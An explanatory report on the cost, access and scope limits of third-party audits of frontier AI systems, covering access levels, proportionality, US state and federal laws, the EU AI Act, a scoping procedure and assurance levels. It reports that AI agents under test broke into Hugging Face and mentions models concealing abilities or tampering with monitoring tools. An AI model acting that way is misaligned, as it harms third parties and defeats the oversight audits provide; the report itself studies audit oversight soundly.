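# Cost and scope limits on third-party audits of frontier AI systems

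## What an external audit of a frontier AI system involves

In an external audit of an AI system, people outside the company examine a developer's systems, practices or claims and reach a finding on a stated question or standard. For the most capable systems, a handful of private evaluators do most of this work, alongside government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These audits usually happen because the developer agreed to them, under contracts the public never sees.

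Every audit requires money and computing time, takes engineers away from other work, and exposes some of the developer's secrets to more people. Auditors ask for more access, and developers resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe this dispute as unresolved.

### Frontier systems, audits and evaluations

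An AI system is a model (the trained network) plus the software around it: the standing instructions, the filters and the tools it can use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model or system as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best available on a wide range of capability benchmarks. They prefer this to a threshold based on computing power or money because capability tracks risk more directly. A system can therefore stop being frontier without changing, because its competitors have improved.

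Under one definition, frontier AI auditing means that third parties rigorously verify and evaluate a developer's work. They verify its safety and security claims, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information."

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. For example, if a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, the auditor checks that figure against the records. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any measurement of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The everyday sense, a test of what an AI system does or can do, is narrower and more useful for counting costs. An audit may include several evaluations in this sense, or none if the auditor is checking only whether the company followed its own release procedure.

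An evaluation can end with a measurement, such as "The model completed 40% of the hacking tasks." An audit must also reach a conclusion, such as whether the company was right to say that the model falls below the company's own danger threshold. This conclusion requires a standard, a judgment about whether the tasks were the right ones, and some assurance that the tested model is the one customers will use.

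The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, divides the work differently. It lists three jobs for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own work, testing the same claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The first two can produce a finding on a claim, but the third is mostly hired help, and a company that reports it as external scrutiny is using the term too loosely.

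### What an auditor may ask for

Disputes over an audit usually start with the auditor's access to the model, which has three levels. For example, an auditor might want to test whether a chatbot would help someone write malicious software.

- With black-box access the auditor sees only outputs. She sends requests and reads the answers.
- With grey-box access she sees some further signals, such as output probabilities. The chatbot refuses, but the numbers show that it gave a 4% chance to beginning a helpful reply instead, so one user in 25 who repeats the request might get one.
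- With white-box access she can look inside, at the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the activations (the values that pass through it as it works). She can then check whether the model internally represents the answer it claims not to know.

Definitions of black-box and grey-box access vary between papers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put it under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but not its weights or training data, as a business does when it runs on another company's model. An agreement that provides for "grey-box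 access" without further detail therefore leaves much of the auditor's access undefined.

An external audit can involve more than testing the model as developed. An auditor may want a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse, to tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. The auditor may also ask about training data, for which Charnock and colleagues describe increasing levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, the developer names the topics it excluded. At a higher level, it gives the share of the data with dangerous uses, and at the highest, it lets the evaluator run controlled queries on the datasets. The auditor may also ask for documents (internal test reports, incident reports, board minutes), usage logs, and interviews with staff. Interviews are often the only way to learn whether the developer follows its written procedures.

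An auditor also needs compute, either her own machines or an allowance of queries to the developer's. Some evaluators have hit what Brundage and colleagues call "crushingly low rate limits". A test that needs 50,000 answers is impractical if the limit is a few hundred a day.

As of January 2026, the deepest audit arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of gave auditors the ordinary query interface for testing, some documents, chains of thought, helpful-only models, private assurances from the company on particular points and one staff interview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later pilot with broader access, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information.

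How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that an application's inputs and outputs may be enough to show whether it produced unlawfully unequal outcomes. An auditor needs far more access to determine what a thief could do with a stolen model.

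### The burdens

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, and used roughly $400,000 of query credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The approximately 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Compute can therefore partly replace auditor time, but with some loss of reliability.

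Audits also take up the developer's staff time. OpenAI staff had to assemble those datasets and answer questions about them while the company's own investigation was still running. Even re-running a developer's test may require a near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and someone who knows where to find them. Charnock and colleagues add that setting up the safeguards around deep access takes experienced people, and that a company may have few such people or none with time to spare.

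Developers stress security risk more than any other burden, with some justification. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary query access can be used to extract training data or train a copycat model. Auditors also become targets. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for querying public models and ran up usage worth about $600,000 over three weeks. Nobody noticed for a while, partly because an evaluator's usage is normally heavy and erratic, and partly because the credits were free and the key had no spending limit. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in that incident or in a second one in May, but acknowledges that during the second a bug had left some sensitive model outputs open to anyone who found the bug.

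Privacy is a separate concern because an audit can put people at risk who are not party to the audit agreement. To use NTIA's example, auditing a lending model for bias may require personal data about loan applicants, who were not consulted.

The last problem is delay. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. A longer evaluation may delay the release. If it doesn't, the developer may keep changing the model during the evaluation, so the results may describe a version that is never released.

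Some of these burdens grow with scope and some are there from the first day, roughly as follows.

| Burden | Grows with scope | Mostly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor time | Questions to answer, transcripts to read, people to interview | Negotiating terms, learning the system |
| Compute | Queries, repeat runs, models under test | Getting the test software to work |
| Developer's engineering support | Each further dataset, tool or special model version | A liaison, accounts, a secure workspace |
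| Security and privacy risk | Depth of access, amount of sensitive data the auditor holds | The auditor's security programme |
| Delay | Testing time, follow-up requests | Contracts and vetting before the first query |

An audit involves more fixed work than one might guess. METR (2026) reports that it protects confidential information with six levels of confidentiality, an animal codename for every non-public model, a secret copy of its evaluation code for each engagement, one-to-one training with mock questioning, and security tests at least once a year. Most of these measures are in place whether the audit covers one question or twenty. Halving the questions therefore does not halve the cost, and a second audit by the same team should cost less than the first.

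Security risk rises in steps, depending on the kind of access an auditor has. Another thousand black-box queries add very little risk, but putting a copy of the weights on an outside server adds a great deal. A developer worried mainly about theft therefore gains almost nothing from cutting the number of tests.

### Proportionality

Proportionality is the requirement that the burden of an examination be justified by what is at stake and what the examination is likely to show. As a rough rule, a further step is worth taking when

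*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that the step corrects a finding that would otherwise be wrong, *L* is the harm that the wrong finding would do, and *B* is the burden of the step. Nobody has these numbers with any precision. The rule is still useful for what it excludes. Enormous stakes do not justify a step that could not change the answer, and neither does the fact that the step is cheap for the person asking.

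Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives usable instructions for a certain crime in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts. A very narrow audit allows 300 independent attempts, and none succeeds. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. For 300 attempts, that is 1%, a hundred times the claimed maximum, so the audit incurs its fixed costs without confirming or refuting the claim.

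In an audit with no limits, the auditor might demand the weights, all customer logs and two years of staff email. Lawyers would argue for months, an outside organisation would end up holding many private conversations, and the developer would have replaced the model by the time the report appeared. Answering the question would require about 30,000 attempts, since 3/30,000 is 1 in 10,000, with realistic requests and a reliable way to score the answers. That takes a hundred times the compute of the narrow audit but no deeper access.

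In practice, the parties must set the limits before anyone knows what the evidence looks like. Brundage and colleagues would make access proportional to the assurance sought (how much confidence the finding has to support) and to the risks that people believe, before the audit, the company's systems pose. That seems right but somewhat circular, because those beliefs come largely from the developer, whose claims the audit is there to check. The developer also knows best how burdensome the audit would be and has an incentive to exaggerate, while the auditor bears little of the burden and may be inclined to understate it.

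The Hugging Face investigation covered seven agreed questions and left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The investigation was originally planned for two days, but after the first visit the researchers had questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets, and after the second they reported that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back each time and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts before the end of the last visit. If the investigation had ended after the original two days, its findings would have rested on the less complete set. The narrow scope still saved time. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one gets basic facts to the public sooner.

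### Two settings

Outsiders can examine a frontier system in two ways. The first is evaluation by agreement or under regulation, in which the developer invites the auditor or a statute requires it to accept one, and the two sides settle the terms. The developer can leave a voluntary arrangement. In METR's pilot, for example, any of the four companies could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

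The second is a lawsuit, in which an opponent requests the information and a court can compel an answer. A US civil case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint. The defendant answers it or asks the judge to dismiss it. The two sides' lawyers confer on a plan for gathering evidence, the judge sets a timetable, and the case enters discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The producing party, which holds the evidence, must supply what the requesting party asks for or object. Evidence can mean documents, written answers, sworn interviews, or the inspection of a thing, such as a dataset or a piece of software.

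When the two sides in a federal case cannot agree on whether a discovery request is excessive, a magistrate judge often decides. The court's district judges appoint magistrate judges for renewable eight-year terms. The district judge keeps the case but refers discovery disputes to the magistrate judge, who hears both sides and can order the evidence produced, narrow the request, attach conditions or refuse it. The losing side can object to the district judge, who will normally overturn the ruling only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

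## How laws limit who is audited and what auditors examine

Legislatures have to limit audits years in advance, for companies and models that may not exist yet, whereas a judge can narrow an examination after a dispute has begun. A legislature can decide how big a developer must be before anyone audits it, what standard the auditor applies, how often the audit recurs, what the auditor may see, who reads the result and when the duty begins. Each of these decisions saves someone money and rules out some findings before the audit starts.

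Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement a significant step beyond the earlier laws of California and New York. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

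A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, would require a similar yearly audit nationwide and add a deeper examination for the largest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that six members from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and that it went to two House committees that day and had seen no further action by early September. California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one, and the European Union allows its regulator to evaluate a model when the regulator has a reason to.

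The Illinois and federal texts both rely on a "frontier AI framework", the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

| Law | Who is covered | Standard | How often | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million revenue in the preceding year | The developer's own framework | Yearly | 1 January 2028 |
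| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | The developer's own framework | Yearly | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (proposed) | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every 6 months | One year after the first assessor with spare capacity gets a licence |
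| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer; auditors must register | State law, if a company chooses an audit | No requirement | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | The Act's duties, or systemic risk | When the regulator has grounds | August 2026 |

### Size thresholds

Both US texts classify a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the computing used for any later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. It also counts a company together with its affiliates, so the company cannot avoid the law by splitting itself up.

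The FRONTIER Act also limits coverage by how much a company spends on AI. Congressman Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that this confines the bill to a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. The case for this is strong, because much of an audit's cost is fixed and a company with 40 employees has far fewer people to spare than one with 4,000.

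The thresholds miss two kinds of developer. The first kind needs less computing to train an equally capable model. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a rival with a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half that. Only the first company faces an audit, though the two models are equally dangerous. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years and take algorithmic efficiency into account, but who may only raise them. Greater efficiency is mostly a reason to lower the computing threshold, which would take another act of Congress.

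The second is the developer with no customers. A laboratory that spent $3 billion in three years and sold nothing would not have to be audited under either text, since both require revenue. The gap is smaller under the federal text, because its threshold of $50 million over three years is much easier to reach than the Illinois threshold of $500 million in one year. The gap still matters because a model can do damage before it earns any revenue, even during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack.

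The federal bill also limits which harms count. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition excludes many other concerns about AI from the audit. For example, a model could help defraud a million people of $500 each, in separate incidents, and the $500 million in losses would fall outside the audit's scope.

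### Compliance or adequacy

The choice of standard affects cost more than any other setting. Auditors can check whether the developer kept the commitments in its framework (a compliance audit) or whether those commitments were good enough (an adequacy assessment).

A developer's framework might promise one test of hacking ability before each release, and a delay if the model solves more than 90% of the tasks. Suppose the model solves 85% and the developer starts selling it. A compliance auditor would read the records, interview a few staff, confirm that the company ran the test and reported the score correctly, and sign off. An adequacy assessor would ask why the threshold is 90%, whether the tasks resemble real attacks, and whether a determined user could get more out of the model than the company's testers did. She would need specialists, her own tests and probably a helpful-only version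 of the model to answer those questions.

So the compliance audit is much cheaper, but a weak framework can still get a clean report. Under the rule *p* × *L* > *B*, the audit's burden *B* is low, but if the mistake lies in the 90% line, its chance *p* of correcting it is about zero. Compliance audits also give developers an incentive to make vague promises, because an auditor can report a skipped test if the developer promised ten specific ones, but will find almost nothing to report if it promised only "appropriate testing".

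Compliance audits are still worth having because a company in a hurry to release a model may well skip steps it set for itself, and outsiders with access to the records can discover this at modest cost. Weak frameworks are also less of a problem if someone other than the developer sets minimum requirements. The federal bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to issue such requirements, on matters such as risk thresholds, the security of model weights and responses to incidents. How much this helps depends on how specific the requirements are, since a rule could require a developer to have a risk threshold without specifying the level.

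For the largest developers, the bill also requires a licensed "independent verification organization", or IVO, to assess whether risk mitigation is adequate, meaning good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Read literally, this test is very broad, because the IVO must assess the model's benefits as well as its dangers. A sufficiently useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would make a less useful one fail. The bill reduces this problem somewhat by requiring each licence applicant to submit its benchmarks and methods in advance, so the IVO and the developer will at least know roughly how the work will proceed.

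The licensing rules push up the cost of an assessment. If a model that an IVO has verified later falls short, the IVO loses its licence unless it had already identified the failure, recommended adequate corrections and can show that the developer ignored them. A prudent IVO will therefore ask for a lot of material and write down every weakness it can think of. The bill also pushes the cost down by making IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

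The duties also overlap. A very large developer owes both a yearly compliance audit and an adequacy report at least every six months. After each adequacy report, it must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's view of whether the developer followed its framework, which the compliance audit also covers. A developer could presumably hire one organisation for both jobs and have it reuse the evidence, but if it hires two, it pays both to read the same records.

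The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a similar pairing, with one set of standards for meeting the state's legal requirements and another for systems that substantially exceed them. The version that became law includes neither set.

### Frequency and start dates

A yearly audit spreads the fixed costs over twelve months, and auditors and developers can plan for it. But developers release models more often than once a year. If a company releases a model in February and replaces it in October, a report the following January describes a model that is no longer in use. The report may still reveal bad practices that carry over to the next model, which is the best argument for auditing the company's practices along with its products.

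The FRONTIER Act handles this better for the top tier than for the others. The IVO decides how often to report, subject to the six-month minimum, and must file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. After a regular report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will change, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of those plans. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

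This arrangement is flexible but hard for either side to budget for. A developer will owe at least two reports a year, with no upper limit. The statute leaves the amount of work to the IVO's professional judgment and to regulations that do not exist yet.

Delayed start dates also save money, by giving developers time to prepare and auditors time to set up. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins note that the audit requirement does not start until 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the duties that begin in 2027, which include publishing safety practices and reporting serious incidents. During that year, the public will have developers' own accounts of their compliance, but no state-mandated auditor will check them.

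If the federal bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence that October, the very large developers would have until October 2028, about 21 months after enactment, to hire one. If no suitable IVO ever got a licence, the adequacy requirement would never take effect. But a single IVO with room for one client would trigger the deadline for every developer in the tier, including those it had no staff to assess.

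The sponsors seem to have worried about this. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are of the AI industry. These reports will show any shortage of IVOs but won't fix it.

The bill could also affect the Illinois audits. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting, and the clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. One national audit would be cheaper than several state audits with different rules. But the federal compliance audit would begin a year after enactment. If Congress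 passed the bill in late 2027 and the clause displaced the Illinois audit immediately, developers might not be required to have an audit for most of 2028.

### What the auditor may see and must report

The Illinois law sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, adds that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

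The House bill spells out access in more detail. The compliance auditor gets timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. Her report must then cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with its framework
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
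- the developer's internal controls, including which senior people are responsible for the framework and whether they have real authority
- how she did the audit, what kinds of information she reviewed, who took part and how they handled conflicts of interest

The most important limit, "reasonably necessary," should keep an auditor who is checking one release decision from obtaining two years of staff email. Companies and auditors can still disagree about what is reasonably necessary, usually while the auditor is waiting for the documents. If a company refuses a request, the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for each day of violation. Penalties that large will make most companies take the requirement seriously, but getting test results through a lawsuit is slow.

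The developer may also forbid the compliance auditor to copy, keep or remove material, restrict her note-taking and require her to work on its premises. These security rules greatly reduce the risk of a leak, but they could make some audits unworkable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack might have read only a few dozen transcripts if they had worked in a locked room with just a notepad. A developer that wants both tight rules and a credible finding will have to provide computers and analysis software on site.

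The bill is stricter with developers when the examiner is an IVO. Security and confidentiality rules must then be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. Compliance auditors must describe their methods and the material they reviewed, but they have no explicit duty to disclose such limits. This looks like a mistake, because readers need to know whether a compliance report is short because there was little wrong or because the auditor saw very little.

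Confidentiality also determines who can act on a finding. A developer may redact a published audit report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions. The Under Secretary receives an IVO's unredacted report at the same time as the developer and can review redactions that an official thinks are too broad. The bill is unclear about the compliance audit. One provision gives the Under Secretary the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send her an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Sending her the unredacted copy would be more useful, since regulators would struggle to follow up on a finding they cannot read.

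### California's rules for auditors

California began by regulating auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in the state.

Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit in California from 2029 must register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Mondaq. An audit is covered if it examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The rules may therefore not apply when a laboratory pays outsiders to measure how well its model writes malicious software for reasons other than complying with state law. Reports on covered audits must state the scope, the results, the remedies for any deficiencies, whether the company followed its internal safety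 standards, and the audit's limitations.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the state's version of the IVO, for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It also tells the agency to avoid duplication where practicable by accepting earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. According to a Mondaq article, this is a significant saving, but acceptance is not automatic and somebody must check for gaps. The most obvious gap is that a new model release can make much of an earlier audit out of date.

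A company might volunteer for an audit because it could help the company defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It is unclear how courts will apply that phrase, so a company might reasonably decide to buy the narrowest audit that a judge would still take seriously.

On 18 September, after a run of security incidents that included the Hugging Face attack, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which set new deadlines. The agency must publish criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months sooner than SB 813 required, and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November.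 They were to consider independent monitors inside AI laboratories, outside verification of companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, and an emergency shutoff for dangerous models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes well beyond the September laws. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers continually with sufficient access to their models, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Testing and verification would continue throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety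 Standards* (2026).

This would largely remove the weak-framework problem, because the developer would no longer write the standard it must meet. But the audit would never really end, and a state agency would have to keep technical standards current in a field where they date quickly. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, to protect their independence, and that it add a surcharge to audit fees to fund a public computing service, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The surcharge would make every audit slightly more expensive, even though the state wants more audits. None of these suggestions is binding, but legislators could propose bills from 7 December.

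The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Voluntary audits can begin without waiting years for rulemaking. But a company can narrow or stop an audit it finds too burdensome, and the companies most likely to do so are those that most need outside scrutiny.

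### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. This presumption applies whatever the developer's revenue. The Act doesn't require yearly third-party audits. Instead, Article 92 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a model when it has grounds to do so.

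1. The AI Office can request documents and information from the provider under Article 91. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal testing and safeguards before it asks for the model.
2. After consulting a board of member-state representatives, it may open an evaluation on either of two grounds. One is that the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. The other is that it wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts.
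3. The Commission requests access to the model, through the ordinary query interface or by other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the possible fines.
4. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing on its behalf.
5. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

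This order of steps saves a good deal of work because the regulator reviews documents before seeking model access, and a provider that answers well at the first step may never reach the third. The weakness is that somebody has to suspect a problem first. An Article 92 evaluation depends on an alert, or on documents that fail to satisfy the regulator, while a yearly audit can find things that nobody was looking for. Article 92 also sets no limit on computing time, duration or the number of requests. The Commission must adopt implementing rules for the working arrangements, including how it chooses its experts, and the burden will depend heavily on those rules.

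The requirement for routine outside testing comes from the Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, along with engineering support and suitable access to the model. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of adequate time, so some evaluations may be shorter.

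There are two exemptions from external testing. The first applies when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full risk assessment. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model does no better on relevant light-weight benchmarks and brings no materially different risks. This avoids repeating the same tests for a minor update, but it relies on light-weight benchmarks to decide whether more extensive testing is necessary. A new ability that those benchmarks don't measure could go undetected.

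The second exemption applies when a developer has looked early enough for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. Some such exemption is unavoidable while there are so few evaluators. But a developer that offers only one week of access and a small query allowance may find no qualified evaluator willing to do the work. The Code then requires the developer to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides for itself whether the model's risks are acceptable.

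## Agreeing the scope before the audit begins

Even when a statute sets the standard for an audit, the auditor and the developer must agree on which questions the auditor will answer, which version of the model she will test, what she may read and when she will stop. The order matters because each decision limits the options for the next.

### The scoping sequence

The two sides start by identifying the decision that the audit should inform. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, compute, access or expertise to identify that decision first, according to UK AISI, its British counterpart. A board that meets next month to decide whether to release a model needs findings about that model before the meeting. An insurer setting next year's premium cares more about the company's usual practices. If the auditor skips this step,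 even careful work may arrive after the release or cover a model that nobody is making a decision about.

The auditor and developer should next agree on questions narrow enough to answer in the time available. In three weeks, an auditor can find out how many of 40 hacking tasks a model completes without help, but not whether the model is "safe". Vague questions give the auditor a reason to ask for everything and the developer a reason to dispute each request.

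Then the two sides agree on the standard before the auditor has any results. If they haven't set a limit and the model completes 12 of the 40 tasks, the developer has a strong incentive to argue for a limit of 13.

After that they agree on the exact version of the model and safeguards that the auditor will test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make an audit out of date, such as new standing instructions, a looser filter, an extra tool or a different rule for routing requests between models. These changes can make the product more dangerous even if the trained network stays the same. The auditor therefore needs a record of the settings she tested and some way to check that customers get the same ones. Otherwise her findings may not apply to the system customers use.

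Auditors can list the evidence they need only after the audit's questions are settled. Test queries show whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, but auditors need dated records and staff interviews to establish whether the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues warn that without such a list, auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest, often without noticing.

The list of evidence determines how much access and time the auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues want the agreement to specify what she may examine, how she may use and store it, and when the developer may expand, restrict or withdraw her access. The agreement should also cover mundane details. METR reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used an AI model to help them read transcripts of hacking, but the model's safety filters interfered until OpenAI provided a version without them.

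Before either side knows the results, the auditor and developer should also agree on what the auditor may publish and what the developer may redact. A developer that has seen a bad result will claim more of the report as trade secrets than it would have before the audit.

Finally, they need a procedure for widening the audit or ending it. Without one, an auditor who finds a serious problem on her last afternoon can only report it. The developer worries that, having agreed to three weeks, it may still be answering follow-up questions after three months. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over scope or burden quickly to an independent mediator. They also propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do.

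### A scope statement for an invented audit

The following statement is invented, as are the company (Larch), its coding assistant (Larch-4) and the auditor (Tern).

1. Decision: Larch's board will decide on 12 March 2027 whether to release Larch-4.
2. Question: With its safeguards on, how often does Larch-4 give usable help with writing malicious software?
3. Standard: Larch claims that fewer than 1 in 100 such requests succeed. Tern will make 1,000 requests. It will call the claim supported if at most 4 succeed, contradicted if 16 or more succeed, and unresolved otherwise.
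4. Version: Tern will test the release candidate of 8 February, with the instructions, filters and tools that customers will get. Larch will report any later change, and Tern will repeat 100 requests on the public version within a week of release.
5. Evidence: Tern will write its own requests and keep them secret. It will also read Larch's records of its internal tests and interview the two engineers who ran them.
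6. Access and time: Tern gets ordinary query access, the filter's logs and 15 working days from 10 February.
7. Publication: Tern will publish the question, method, result and limits by 31 March. Larch may redact trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker, but not the result. Tern will state whether any redaction hides something important.
8. Widening and ending: If 10 or more of the first 500 requests succeed, Tern gets five more working days, a version of Larch-4 without filters, and access to Larch's two other products that use the same filters. Anything beyond that needs a new agreement. If Larch cancels the release, testing stops and Tern publishes what it has found so far.

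The trigger in the last clause balances the risk of adding an unnecessary week against the risk of missing a high success rate. If the true rate were exactly 1%, ten or more of the first 500 requests would succeed about 3% of the time, so Larch runs only a small risk of an unnecessary week. If the true rate were 3%, the trigger would add the week about 93% of the time. The main reason to write the trigger down in advance is that the extra week ends on 9 March, before the board meets.

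The statement leaves out a lot, including whether Larch-4 can carry out an attack by itself and whether Larch's own staff use a version with no filters. Those may be good questions for another audit, but Tern's report should make clear that this one did not address them.

### Assurance levels

A scope statement describes what the auditor examined, but readers also need to know how far to trust her conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

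| Level | What the auditor gets | Duration | What she can catch | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; chains of thought and output probabilities; a few internal documents; the company's written assurances | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
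| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; past incidents; interviews in several departments | Months at least | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results and broken policies in the areas she samples | Problems outside her sample; secret systems; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
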